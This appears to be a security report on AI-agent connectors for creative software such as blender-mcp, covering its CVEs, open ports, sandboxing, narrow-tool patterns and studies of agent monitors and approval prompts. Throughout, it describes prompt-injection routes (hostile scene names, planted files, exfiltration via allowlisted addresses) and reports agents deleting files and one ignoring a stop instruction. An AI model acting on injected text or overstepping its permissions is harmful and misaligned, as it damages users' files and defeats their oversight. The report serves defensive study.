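1. Does any tool run whatever code it receives, or does each perform a fixed operation? Tools with "execute", "run" or "script" in their names need a closer look.
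2. Which programs and machines can connect to it, and do they need a password or token?
3. What does it download, both at installation and while the agent works?
4. Where can it write files?
5. Who maintains it, and how did they handle the last security report?

The community project blender-mcp is a useful test of these questions because it is popular and had four entries added to CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, in 2026. Siddharth Ahuja develops it independently of Blender's official server, which also runs model-written code without guards. The project is now called MCP for Blender. According to *blender-mcp is now mcp-for-blender* on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, installing the old package now installs the new one.

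### What its tools can run

The *BlenderMCP* documentation lists nine tools. One, execute_blender_code, runs Python that the agent writes for modelling, materials, animation and similar work. The others let the agent look at the scene, import or generate models, and manage the connection and data collection. Because the code tool accepts any Python by default, restricting the other eight would do little to limit the agent.

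A long list of harmless-looking tools can hide one that runs arbitrary code. *FreeCAD MCP*, a connector for an open-source CAD program, has separate tools for creating, editing and deleting objects, but also one that runs arbitrary Python. An approval should give the exact package name, because different connectors can have similar names. PyPI's *MCP server for controlling Blender via AI assistants* describes blender-mcp-server, which is a different connector from blender-mcp.

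Blender-mcp has a safe mode, off by default, that checks each script before it runs. It blocks scripts that read or write files directly, start other programs, use the network or install code that keeps running afterwards. Modelling, rendering and saving still work. The documentation gives no test results for safe mode. When it blocks a script, the agent receives the reason and can try again. This helps an agent correct honest mistakes, but it also gives an agent manipulated by an attacker more attempts to get past the check.

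The project also offers a container, an isolated environment for running a program, but only the MCP server runs inside it. Blender and any Python the agent sends it still run on the user's own machine, so the container doesn't protect the user's files from the agent's scripts.

### Who can connect to it

Blender-mcp's add-on listens for commands on a network port, a numbered channel through which programs exchange data. The port has no authentication or encryption, so anyone who can reach it can run Python inside Blender. By default, only programs on the same machine can reach it. For connections from another machine, the documentation recommends an SSH tunnel, which is encrypted and requires a login.

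The add-on starts listening on a port whenever Blender opens, even if the user doesn't plan to use an agent. Disabling the add-on between sessions closes the port. Safe mode is a setting of the MCP server, so it probably doesn't check code that another program sends directly to the add-on.

### What it downloads and where it writes

The quickest way to install blender-mcp is a single command that downloads and runs a script. The script finds the AI applications on the computer, lets the user choose which to connect, edits their settings and enables the Blender add-on. It keeps backups of the files it changes. An administrator who wants to see each step can follow the manual instructions instead.

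During a task, the agent can import models from the online libraries Poly Haven, Sketchfab and Poly Pizza. Search results can contain text written by strangers, such as model names. Some text also stays in the scene, where later agents can read it. For example, the connector attaches a line crediting the creator to imported Poly Pizza models, which helps users comply with the licence. Poly Haven models arrive as Blender files, so auto-run should stay off.

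The project also collects data from the user's computer. By default, this includes a random installation ID, the name of each tool used, whether it worked and some system details. If the user agrees, the project also collects prompts, generated code, screenshots and scene data, and may use them to train AI models. Some AI applications may ask for this consent at the start of a conversation, so a studio with confidential projects should tell its artists to refuse. A setting turns off all collection.

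Three of the CVE entries concern the way blender-mcp handles addresses and files that it receives:

| Entry | Flaw | Possible result | Fix status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-10661 | A supplied image address reaches the function that opens files | Limited disclosure of data | Patch exists in a contributor's copy; not confirmed in the main project |
| CVE-2026-10662 | The server fetches a ZIP file from whatever address it receives | Requests to systems an outsider could not reach directly | Same patch, same status |
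| CVE-2026-66004 | A Poly Haven download could write outside its intended folder | Overwriting the user's files, including ones that later run code | Fixed in the main project |

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-10661* (2026) and *CVE-2026-10662* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, link to one patch for both flaws. A contributor wrote the patch in a separate copy of the code and submitted it to the project as pull request 205. OSV's *CVE-2026-10661* (2026), an entry in an open-source vulnerability database last updated on 28 October, lists the fix only in the contributor's copy. OffSeq's *Server-Side Request Forgery in ahujasid blender-mcp (CVE-2026-10662)* advises users to check that their version includes the patch.

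These databases may be missing a later fix. The current documentation lists a single tool for generating models and mentions neither flaw, so the developer may also have rewritten the affected code. Someone who knows a little Python can check whether the project accepted the pull request and whether the installed code matches it.

CVE-2026-66004 was the most serious of the three because a file written to the wrong place can run long after the agent has finished. The flaw was in a download function, so even an agent that never wrote a script could have triggered it. According to VulnCheck's *BlenderMCP Path Traversal via download_polyhaven_asset API*, an attacker could exploit it by intercepting the connection to Poly Haven or through prompt injection. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-66004* (2026) dates the entry to 24 July.

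### Who maintains it

Blender-mcp is active and popular, but one person owns it. In mid-November 2026, Enterprise DNA's directory listing *ahujasid/blender-mcp* showed 34,405 GitHub stars (users' bookmarks) and a code change within the previous day. It also showed that half of reported issues had waited more than a month for a first reply.

According to the CVE entry for the code tool, dated 2 June, the project had not yet responded to the report. With replies this slow, the silence may not have been a refusal. Either way, users of a connector with a published flaw may wait weeks to learn whether it will be fixed.

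Enterprise DNA gave the project 30 out of 100 for maintenance and 100 out of 100 in an automatic security check. The check examines published information such as advisories and the licence but does not run the code, and Enterprise DNA cautions that it is not a security assessment. The perfect score may be due to the project's name change, because the check used the new package name and the CVE entries use the old one. People should search for both names when a project has been renamed.

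Many people may also have old versions. According to the download-statistics site pepy.tech, about half of the old package's downloads in the latest quarter were of versions before 2.0.0, the September release that installs the renamed package. Automated systems made some of these downloads, so the download counts do not measure how many people are affected.

Updating only the MCP server leaves the old add-on in Blender. The project's update command replaces both, but it does not replace an add-on that the user has edited.

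A published security policy gives a connector's users a clearer idea of how its maintainers will handle vulnerabilities. In MCP-FreeCAD's policy, which Glama reproduces, the maintainers promise to test and release a fix before publishing details of the vulnerability. A policy does not guarantee that maintainers will follow it, but users can compare it with the project's past advisories.

### Why the scores for CVE-2026-10688 differ

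CVE-2026-10688 is the entry for blender-mcp's code-running tool. Its severity score ranges from 2.0 to 6.5, depending on where someone looks:

| Score out of 10 | Version of the scoring system | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | CVSS 4.0, adjusted for current threat | A demonstration exploit is public, but there are no reports of real attacks |
| 5.1 | CVSS 4.0, without that adjustment | Assumes that attackers may be using the flaw |
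| 5.5 | CVSS 3.1 | Lowers the score because the attack needs a user's involvement |
| 6.5 | CVSS 2.0 | Has no rating for user involvement |

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) turns a set of ratings, such as how difficult an attack is and how much harm it could do, into a number. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-10688* (2026) gives scores of 2.0, 5.5 and 6.5. Lutra Security's *ahujasid blender-mcp server.py execute_blender_code code injection* (2026) gives a score of 5.1, but lists exactly the same CVSS version 4.0 ratings as the INCIBE page.

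All four scores come from the vulnerability database VulDB, which also registered the flaw. NVD's *CVE-2026-10688 Detail* (2026) has no score from NIST, the US standards agency that runs NVD, and AKAOMA's *CVE-2026-10688 Vulnerability Analysis & Exploit Details* (2026) lists NIST's own analysis as "Deferred".

All four scores also depend on VulDB rating the possible harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability as low. That is hard to justify for a tool that can read, change or delete anything the user can. Changing only those three ratings to "high" raises the CVSS 3.1 score from 5.5 to 8.0. A security team that sorts vulnerabilities by score might never look at an entry marked 2.0.

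Automatic audits also disagree. Two examined Nous Research's skill, which sends code to blender-mcp's add-on. The one on skills.sh rated the skill critical and likened the open port to a backdoor, while Gen Agent Trust Hub's rated the risk medium. Both noted that the skill runs arbitrary code and that users have to download the add-on from a third party, so they seem to differ mainly on how severely to rate an intended feature.

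### Is running any code a vulnerability?

VulDB classifies CVE-2026-10688 as code injection, in which a program runs outside input as code. SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-10688* does too, and describes an attacker who manipulates the tool's input to run arbitrary code remotely. There is a good argument for treating the tool as a vulnerability, because people install blender-mcp to work on 3D scenes, and few probably mean to give an agent access to the rest of their disk. The developer has already written a safe mode that blocks much of that access, but leaves it off by default.

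The tool is arguably not a vulnerability, because it does exactly what its developer intended. Its description, reproduced in Glama's *execute_blender_code*, is to execute arbitrary Python in Blender. Nobody has to smuggle code into it, and the only complete fix would be to remove the tool, which would also remove much of the connector's usefulness. Glama's copy of the documentation and an older one, Archestra's *MCP server from ahujasid/blender-mcp*, both warn that the tool is "powerful but potentially dangerous". However, both also advise users to save their work, which suggests that the warning is more about ruined scenes than stolen files.

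Figma, the interface-design software company, has defended a feature on similar grounds. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-56803* (2025), a plug-in's settings file could run commands on a Windows computer. Figma replied that users could attack only themselves this way, because the step involved doesn't run for plug-ins shared through its community site. NVD's *CVE-2025-56803 Detail* marks the entry as disputed but gives it a severity score of 8.4.

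Figma's defence is reasonable for a plug-in that people write for themselves. It doesn't work as well for blender-mcp, because a downloaded scene can influence the code the model writes, and another program on the computer could send its own code to the open port.

A better precedent is Vulners' *CVE-2026-5029*, an entry for Code Runner MCP Server, a connector built to run code. The flaw in the entry is a mode that accepts code without authentication from anyone who can reach the server, not the ability to run code. By that standard, the tool in blender-mcp is a documented feature, and the vulnerability is the port that accepts code from any program. Prompt injection would remain a risk even if the developer protected the port, since the harmful request would come from the user's own agent.

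If an organisation treats the tool as an ordinary vulnerability, it may wait for a fix that never comes, because users want the feature. In June, Arawa's *CVE-2026-10688* (2026) listed no fix or workaround from the developer. If the organisation dismisses the report because the behaviour is intended, it may never review the risk. When it approves the connector, it should decide whether to accept the risk, based on which files the agent will open and what else is on the machine.

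### Flaws in other connectors

Researchers have found flaws in connectors for other design and game programs that were plainly mistakes, and the developers fixed them:

| Connector | Flaw | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| Autodesk Fusion's MCP extension (CVE-2026-10789) | A malicious web page could run code with the user's rights | 2703.1.20 |
| Framelink, for Figma (CVE-2025-53967) | Anyone able to reach the connector could run commands on its computer | 0.6.3 |
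| Godot MCP, for a game engine (CVE-2026-25546) | A project's file path could carry commands that the computer then ran | 0.1.1 |

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-10789* (2026) lists a score of 9.6 for the Fusion flaw. The user only had to visit the page while Fusion was running with the extension enabled. Code from a web page and code sent to blender-mcp would both run with the user's rights, which makes the 2.0 score for blender-mcp look even less informative. Autodesk itself makes the Fusion extension, so users who choose a vendor's official connector still need to install updates.

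Framelink is a community connector that lets coding agents use Figma designs. OSV's *CVE-2025-53967* (2025) gives a flaw in it a score of 8.0 and rates the possible harm to confidentiality and integrity as high. Imperva's *Another Critical RCE Discovered in a Popular MCP Server* lists theft of source code, design files and access keys among the possible results. Imperva sells a firewall against this kind of attack, but its first advice is to update or move to Figma's official connector. GCVE has a second entry, CVE-2025-15061, for the same function. The two entries may describe the same flaw, but in case they don't, users should install the latest version, not just 0.6.3.

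The Godot flaw shows that fixed operations can be unsafe too. Lutra Security's *Godot MCP is vulnerable to Command Injection via unsanitized projectPath* (2026) lists tools for creating a scene and loading a sprite (a 2D image) among those affected. None of the affected tools seems designed to run commands, but each accepted a project's path and passed it to the system without sanitizing it. Replacing a general code tool with narrow ones still reduces what an agent can do on purpose, if the developer handles their inputs carefully.

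Poor handling of file paths also affected a connector that generates game assets. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7594* (May 2026) records that an exploit was public and that the project had not replied.

Evidence about Unity, another game engine, is weaker. It comes from *Is it just me or are developers not doing enough risk assessment*, a post on Unity's forum by a user who read the code of a community connector with an AI's help and invites corrections. The user reports that the connector runs any C# code, has no authentication and lets the agent turn off its safety checks. If that is accurate, the checks protect against accidents at most, because an agent that follows planted text could turn them off too. Blender-mcp's safe mode is better in this respect because the user sets it in the AI application's configuration and the agent can't turn it off through a tool's inputs. An agent that can edit files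 on the computer might still be able to change that configuration.

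## Limiting what an agent's script can do

When a connector accepts any code, the harm a generated script can do depends on what the script can access. An organisation can limit that access at several levels, from running the script on a separate computer to restricting the interpreter. Limits further from the script are generally harder to get around, but they tend to reduce speed or convenience more.

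| Limit | What enforces it | What a harmful script could still affect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate computer or virtual machine without private data | Separate hardware, or the software that runs the virtual machine | Anything the user copies in | Slower graphics, extra licences, moving files back and forth |
| A sandbox around the application | The operating system | Files and addresses inside the sandbox | Legitimate scripts fail until someone loosens the rules |
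| File permissions and network rules alone | The operating system or a firewall | Everything the rules leave open | Someone has to predict what each task needs |
| Narrow tools instead of a code tool | The connector | Whatever the tools can change | The agent can only do jobs that someone has built a tool for |
| Restrictions inside the interpreter | The process that runs the script | Anything the restrictions overlook | Some legitimate scripts fail |

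Narrow tools differ from the other limits because the agent doesn't send a script. An organisation can combine them with any of the others.

### A separate machine

*SideKernel* (2026) classifies ways of isolating a program by where the boundary lies. A container shares the host computer's kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every program's requests for files and network connections. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a script that takes over everything inside it still has to get through the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine, to reach the host.

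Blender recommends this protection for its own MCP server, but a shared folder that gives access to the user's documents would undo most of the benefit. It is safer to copy in one project and copy out only the result.

The user also has to decide where the agent's client runs. A client inside the virtual machine usually needs the internet to reach its language model, so the user can't just turn the network off. If the client stays on the main computer, the virtual machine can run offline, but any other client tools still run with the user's full rights.

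Python in Excel, a newer engine for Python code in worksheet cells, runs that code on a separate machine. According to Microsoft's *Data security and Python in Excel*, the code runs in Microsoft's cloud, in containers isolated by a hypervisor, and can't access the network or the user's computer or account. An older version of the page says that Microsoft assumes everything in the container is malicious. The code can read only the data its formula refers to and can return only values or images.

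The Excel team gave its reasons in Reddit answers reproduced in PyCoder's Weekly's *Microsoft To Excel Users*, writing that running Python securely on a local machine "is a difficult problem". Unlike a VBA macro, Python in a cell can't access a folder of contracts, let alone delete it, but it could still return a wrong number. The container also doesn't restrict ordinary formulas, so it would not have stopped the image formulas that sent out financial data in PromptArmor's tests.

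The drawbacks mostly concern control and money. heise online's *Python in Excel is now available in Microsoft 365* points out that the code always passes through Microsoft's cloud, and that some companies prefer to keep their code local. Microsoft's *Python in Excel availability* says users need a paid Microsoft 365 subscription, and that faster computing has a monthly limit.

### Graphics cards and licences

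Isolation is harder for 3D programs because they rely on the graphics card. A virtual machine can share the host's card, have a card to itself, or run without one.

Windows Sandbox, a lightweight virtual machine that comes with some editions of Windows, shares the host's graphics card by default. Microsoft warns that sharing can increase the attack surface. If the user turns sharing off, the processor draws the graphics instead, which may be slower. Microsoft calls hardware-accelerated graphics "key to a smooth and responsive user experience".

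Microsoft has abandoned one sharing method, RemoteFX vGPU. It no longer issues security updates for the feature, and since an April 2021 update users have had to remove it from a virtual machine before restarting the machine. As a secure alternative, Microsoft suggests a Windows Server feature that assigns a physical card to a virtual machine. That might suit a studio with its own servers, but few freelance artists run Windows Server or own a spare card.

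Many agent tasks don't need fast graphics, though. Renaming objects or listing missing textures should work with slow drawing. The artist can then inspect and render the scene on the main workstation. The returned file may contain stored scripts, so auto-run should stay off.

Licences can also be an obstacle. Blender is free, but a commercial program may need its own activation inside the virtual machine, and its terms may limit how many computers one person can use it on. Python in Excel, for example, doesn't work with device-based licences or shared computer activation. A studio should check each program's licensing before it builds a process around virtual machines.

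### A sandbox around the application

With a sandbox, the application stays on the user's own computer, and the kernel blocks any request the sandbox's rules don't allow. A sandbox uses fewer resources than a virtual machine, but everything in it shares the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw could let a script escape.

Several coding agents come with a sandbox, but it may not cover a creative application. When an agent starts Blender itself, as in Willison's pelican experiment, Blender runs as one of the agent's commands and can inherit the agent's sandbox. When the agent uses a connector, the user has normally already opened Blender outside the sandbox, so the agent's script runs with the user's full rights even if the agent's own commands are confined.

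Pirch and colleagues found a similar gap in IronClaw, an agent designed with security as a main goal. It runs tools in a restricted environment when it calls them directly, but not when it reaches them through an MCP server. They conclude that a sandbox is effective only if all the relevant effects pass through it. For Blender, this means running the application itself in the sandbox.

Agents also differ in the sandboxing they offer. *Harness Engineering* (2026) compared eleven coding agents in July 2026 and judged that OpenAI's Codex had invested most seriously in sandboxing. Claude Code's sandbox was off by default, and Aider, Mistral Vibe and OpenClaw had none. Codex keeps certain folders read-only even inside a project that the agent may edit, including the folder that holds the version history. A sandbox for a 3D program could protect the startup and add-on folders in the same way, since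 the Maya scripts of 2020 and 2024 persisted by changing a startup file.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. In 41 of them, the sandbox suited the work poorly. Some sandboxes blocked tests, software builds or access to the graphics card. The client then offered to rerun the command without the sandbox, and repeated offers pushed users to turn the sandbox off. Sandboxes also did not stop agents from deleting project files they were allowed to edit.

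### Limits on files and network addresses

A user can restrict access to files and the network without a full sandbox, for example by running the application under a separate Windows account or behind a firewall rule. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, 42% of the cases where they could tell what was harmed involved system files, personal documents or secrets outside the project folder. Limiting the agent to that folder would have prevented many of these cases, but it would not have protected the project itself.

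About 40% of the cases with a known outcome involved some permanent loss, so a sensible rule for a 3D project is to make the original read-only and let the agent work on a copy. The agent will also need to read textures and linked models. Studios often keep these on other drives, so someone has to find those folders and allow access to them first.

Network limits are easier to impose on creative software than on coding tools, because most modelling work doesn't need the internet. Blocking all of Blender's network access would disable online model libraries and little else an artist would notice during a renaming task.

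A list of allowed addresses is weaker than a complete block. Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, reports that PromptArmor found a way to get files out of Anthropic's Cowork agent through an address on its allowed list. Anyone compiling such a list should ask whether outsiders can collect data from each service on it, as well as whether the service is reputable. *Agent libOS* (2026), a proposed control system for agents, explicitly does not cover what a trusted service does with data after receiving it.

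The same rules have to cover every route out of the computer. Blocking web browsing achieves little if the agent can still send email. Of the four agents that Pirch and colleagues examined, only NemoClaw filtered network traffic this thoroughly.

### Judging each request to the operating system

Fixed rules are hard to write because tasks differ. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) tests a system that decides case by case. It intercepts system calls, the requests programs make to the kernel to do things such as open a file or start another program. It approves routine requests from a fixed list and uses a language model to check whether each of the others is safe and needed for the task. It can refuse a single request without stopping the program.

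This matters when a tool does something its name doesn't reveal. In one test, a tool checked a code change as advertised but also tried to delete a system file. AgentBouncer blocked the deletion, and the agent still finished its task.

The researchers combined 85 harmful goals with real programming tasks. Each goal reached the agent in four ways: through text in the request, a malicious tool, a script planted on the computer, or code hidden in the project. That made 340 attacks. They also ran the tasks without any attack, to see how much each defence interfered with ordinary work:

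| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks solved when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 71.5% |
| AgentSpec: fixed rules about commands | 28.8% | 63.5% |
| LlamaGuard-Tool: a model judges each tool call | 11.5% | 1.2% |
| AgentSentinel: a model judges events after they happen | 33.8% | 76.5% |
| AgentBouncer's fixed list alone | 0% | 8.2% |
| AgentBouncer | 10.6% | 72.9% |

The fixed list alone stopped every attack but made the agent almost useless, because it blocked the agent from saving its changes. AgentBouncer let through about one attack in ten and solved about as many tasks as an agent with no defence. Differences of a few points in the last column are probably due to chance, since there were only 85 tasks.

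Supervision lengthened the average task by 79%, from 60 to 108 seconds, and raised the cost of the language models by 38%. The delay matters little for a task that runs in the background, but an artist waiting for each change in a scene would notice it.

Most of the 36 successful attacks did something that looked harmless on its own, such as reading a file that might be sensitive. Attacks that also placed text in the user's request succeeded about twice as often as the others (14.1% against 7.1%), partly because the judging model also received that text. The harmful goals came from an existing collection, so the test doesn't measure how well AgentBouncer would stop an attacker who had studied it.

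None of the tests used a desktop application. Blender would have to run inside the supervised environment, and an artist may be working in the same window as the agent. The kernel would then receive requests from both the artist and the agent's script through one Blender process, with nothing to distinguish them.

### File changes that the user can reverse

Zhong and colleagues developed YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. After each command, the agent sees which files changed and can restore an earlier state. Some effects cannot be reversed, such as a script reading a password, so YoloFS can ask the user before a program opens a sensitive file.

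The researchers gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command also did damage. For example, a code-formatting tool deleted the documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the tasks and asked the user first in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the remaining 3 it accepted the changes, including the deletion of a source folder by a script meant to publish the project. The original files were still intact, so the user could reject the changes.

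YoloFS also didn't interfere with routine work. On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. The user was interrupted an average of 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it.

The projects in the damage test had between 10 and 41 lines of code, so a missing file was easy to spot. A Blender scene can be a single large file, and a report that the file has changed doesn't show which of its thousand objects are missing. A studio could get much of the benefit today by saving a copy of the scene before each agent session and comparing the lists of objects afterwards. YoloFS runs only on Linux and doesn't control the network.

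### Narrow tools and three design patterns

A narrow tool performs one fixed operation, so there is no general script to restrict. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) recommends such tools even for operations that seem harmless. It suggests replacing the command `find`, which can run code on the files it finds, with a tool that can only search.

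Even when an agent has only narrow tools, a hostile file can influence how it uses them. The same researchers start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They describe several design patterns that follow this principle and apply them to an assistant that sorts and renames a user's files. Three of these patterns are particularly relevant to creative software.

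One way to limit an agent is to have the model translate the user's request into actions from a fixed list, without ever seeing the results. Text in a file then can't influence the model, because the model never reads it. But the agent also can't judge the file's contents. In Blender, it could number every object or replace one word with another, but it couldn't find a typo.

In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model decides which tools to call, and in what order, before it reads anything untrusted. Files it reads afterward can't add steps to the plan. If a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to a manager, a hostile calendar entry could change the email's contents, but the assistant would still send only that one email, to the manager.

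This pattern doesn't suit tasks in which one step depends on the result of the previous one. A short plan can also be dangerous if its tools are too powerful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that an assistant limited to finding and moving files could still move private ones to a public network drive. In Blender, a plan to list the names and then run a Python script would offer almost no protection, because the hostile names could influence the script.

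The work can be split between two models. One plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a second model that has no tools. Ordinary software passes results between them, either in a strict format, such as yes or no, or as a labelled value that the planning model can use without seeing its contents.

For the file assistant, this could mean a separate model call for each file. If the task were to collect a month's invoices, each call would return only whether its file was an invoice. A hostile file could get itself wrongly included, but it couldn't affect how other files were treated. The pattern doesn't work for tasks that can't be divided this way, and the planning model may make poor plans because it doesn't have access to the material it is planning for.

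### The renaming task with two narrow tools

To fix typos in the item names of a stranger's Blender scene, the agent needs only two tools, so it gets no tool that runs Python. One tool lists each item's current name with a number, and the other takes a number and a new name and renames that item.

The connector should do some checking as well. It can refuse a number that isn't on the list, a name that is already in use or longer than, say, 60 characters, and any character other than letters, digits, spaces and a few punctuation marks. It should also save the old names so that the user can restore them.

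Blender's official add-on still receives Python, so the connector has to use a script its developer wrote in advance and treat the new name only as data. The Godot connector's flaw came from mishandling this kind of input. Other programs on the computer could still send their code to the add-on.

With this design, planted text could no longer lead the agent to delete a folder or contact a server through the connector. A hostile scene could still cause smaller problems:

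- **Bad names.** The agent might leave typos or swap two names. An export script that looks for an object by name could then fail or choose the wrong one.
- **Text for the next agent.** The agent might copy part of the planted text into a new name. The limits on length and characters leave little room for this but don't rule it out.
- **A misleading report.** The agent's closing message could tell the user something false. The connector can avoid relying on that message by producing its own list of old and new names.
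- **Misuse of other tools.** A coding agent that can also run commands on the computer could still do serious damage, so the user has to turn those tools off for the session.

The two-model pattern would reduce these problems further. A model without tools would correct one name at a time, so a hostile name could affect only its own correction. However, the model could no longer compare names, so it could fix a misspelt "pebbel" but couldn't tell that "GRP-rocks" is the odd one out among the pebbles.

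The main drawback of narrow tools is inflexibility. If an artist next wants to brighten the lights, someone has to write another tool. Narrow tools make the most sense for repetitive work on other people's files. For open-ended work on an artist's own scene, the risk of a hostile file is lower, and a Python tool in a restricted environment may be worth the remaining risk.

### Tracking where a value came from

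Narrow tools also let a system check the source of each value an agent uses. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira et al., 2026) records whether a value, such as the recipient of an email, came from the user's request, a trusted source or an untrusted one. It compares the pattern of sources with earlier legitimate runs and sends doubtful cases to a language model. An email address might be fine if the user asked to write to that person, but suspicious if it came from a calendar entry the user only wanted to delete.

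The researchers tested this on recorded runs of seven agents that did jobs such as banking, shopping and office work. The set contained 126 legitimate runs and 544 successful attacks:

| Defence | Attacks blocked | Legitimate runs allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-Sentry, with rules fitted to the same runs | 94.3% | 95.1% |
| Agent-Sentry, tested on runs left out of the fitting | 93.2% | 87.1% |
| Agent-Sentry, with rules fitted to a different set of runs | 95.0% | 79.1% |
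| Progent: written permission rules | 88.4% | 93.7% |
| CaMeL: a strict form of the two-model pattern | 99.3% | 31.0% |

The headline result, in the top row, comes from rules built using data that included the answers. The next two rows are a better guide to a new deployment, where Agent-Sentry would probably block between an eighth and a fifth of legitimate runs. CaMeL's result shows how much strict separation can reduce usefulness, although the figure comes from the developers of a competing system.

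Agent-Sentry relies on the agent's own model to report where each value came from. Other checks catch some false reports but not all. Agent-Sentry also doesn't try to stop attacks that only change what the agent writes, so it isn't designed to catch the wrong figures in Måløy's Word reports.

This approach would probably do little for a connector with a general Python tool. The tool's only important input is a script the model has just written, and an attacker may have influenced that script in ways that don't show up as a copied address or account number. With a renaming tool, the connector can at least identify which item the agent is trying to change and where the new name came from.

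### Why restrictions inside Python are weaker

A developer can also keep the Python tool and restrict what Python may do, as blender-mcp's safe mode does. This is the easiest limit to get wrong, but also the easiest to add, because it needs no virtual machine or change to the operating system.

One problem is that the restriction runs in the same process as the script. A check written in Python is made of ordinary Python objects, and running code can inspect and change many of them. Python's developers once offered a restricted mode in a module called rexec, but they disabled it in version 2.3 because of security holes they couldn't readily fix.

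A script can also do the same thing in many ways. Zhong and colleagues note that a filter meant to prevent deletion has to recognise several system commands, Python's delete function and many alternatives. Creative applications add save and export commands, which also write to the disk, but modelling scripts need them. Autodesk avoided the problem in 3ds Max by blocking Python altogether in scripts stored in a scene.

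A script that gets past the restriction has all the application's rights, because the kernel can't distinguish its requests from Blender's own. A sandbox around the process doesn't have this weakness, because the kernel checks each request for a file, however the script was written.

Some languages are easier to confine through their own runtime. *SideKernel* lists WebAssembly, a format for running code in a restricted environment, among the systems that set the boundary there. WebAssembly code can call only the functions that the surrounding program gives it, so a developer starts with no access and adds what the script needs. Office Scripts are limited in a similar way. With Python, by contrast, the developer starts with full access and tries to remove the dangerous parts.

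Restrictions inside Python are still worth turning on because they can catch an agent's mistakes, such as a script that writes directly to the wrong folder. For a scene from a stranger, they should supplement a sandbox or virtual machine.

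## Checking scripts before they run and testing the set-up

Limiting what a script can reach still leaves at least the project itself exposed, so most set-ups also try to catch harmful scripts before they run. A person can read and approve each script, software can scan it, or the model can refuse to write it. Researchers and vendors have measured how often people and models let harmful actions through, and people did poorly. Hardly any such figures exist for scanners that check project files.

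### What a reviewer needs to see

Suppose an agent tries to correct the names in a scene of a thousand objects, and its client shows the artist 60 lines of Python above an "Allow" button. To judge the script, the artist has to read Python, recognise the lines that access the disk or the network, and check the new names. Many artists can't read Python, and few would have the patience to check the names.

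Most approval prompts show less than that. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the prompts in current products. The most basic ones request permission for an action without giving any context. Some explain why the action is risky. The most informative show the exact changes to a file or a plan for the whole task, but for a single command, products rarely offer either and typically show the raw command on one line.

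Approving one line can authorise far more than the line shows. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a routine-looking command that runs a set-up script, where approving the command approves whatever code the script contains. Uninformative prompts played a part in 31 of their 290 reports of agents misusing files. A short Blender script that loads a second file has the same problem.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which looks at how software practitioners make permission decisions, recommends showing the important actions, the resources the agent uses, and whether the user can recover from a mistake. For a creative application, a useful prompt would include:

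- the objects, cells or layers that will change, with their old and new values
- every file, program and network address the script uses outside the document
- the copy from which the user could restore the original
- the full script, including any code it loads from elsewhere
- how long the approval lasts

The connector should compile this list itself, for instance by running the script on a copy of the scene in a sandbox and comparing the result with the original. The agent's own description isn't enough, as Claude for Excel's original label, "Add visualization", showed.

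Like GPT for Excel and Sheets, some coding agents allow approvals that last a whole session or longer. If the approved tool can run arbitrary Python, the user is also approving scripts that haven't been written yet.

Refusing a script also may not prevent its effect. *Let the Agent Do It?* raises the question of what "deny" means when an agent can find another way. An artist who refuses a script that deletes unused materials may get a second script that does the same thing with a different command. A refusal should therefore pause the task until the user has said what they objected to.

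The client also has to enforce the pause. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, mentions a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway and didn't stop when told to.

### How often people approve harmful actions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it approval fatigue when people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those commands were probably safe, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless.

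Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

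The testers weren't working on their own projects, so some may have clicked through because nothing of their own was at risk, but knowing that they were being evaluated should have made them more careful. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome because it published the result to support a feature that interrupts its customers less. The exact percentage may not hold elsewhere, but per-script approval would look dependable only if the figure were wrong by a very wide margin.

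Yan found that people did better under easier conditions. In the study, 113 participants without a professional software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, purchases and similar tasks. Of the agent's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who approved every action individually let about 40% of those 7 through. When a model reviewed the actions instead, about 46% got through.

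A third group wrote standing rules beforehand, such as "never" for deleting things or "ask" for spending money. They let through about 60% of unrequested actions, the worst result of the three groups. The rules themselves did little harm, because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and so still had to make most of the decisions later. Participants approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group.

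Yan's participants refused about 60% of the unwanted actions when they saw all of them, while Anthropic's testers refused 14%. The two studies are too different for a strict comparison, but the conditions probably explain part of the gap. Yan's participants saw 18 prompts in plain language and had just practised on examples. More than a third of the actions were unwanted, so refusing was normal. In contrast, an artist who approves scripts all day might see one harmful script in a thousand.

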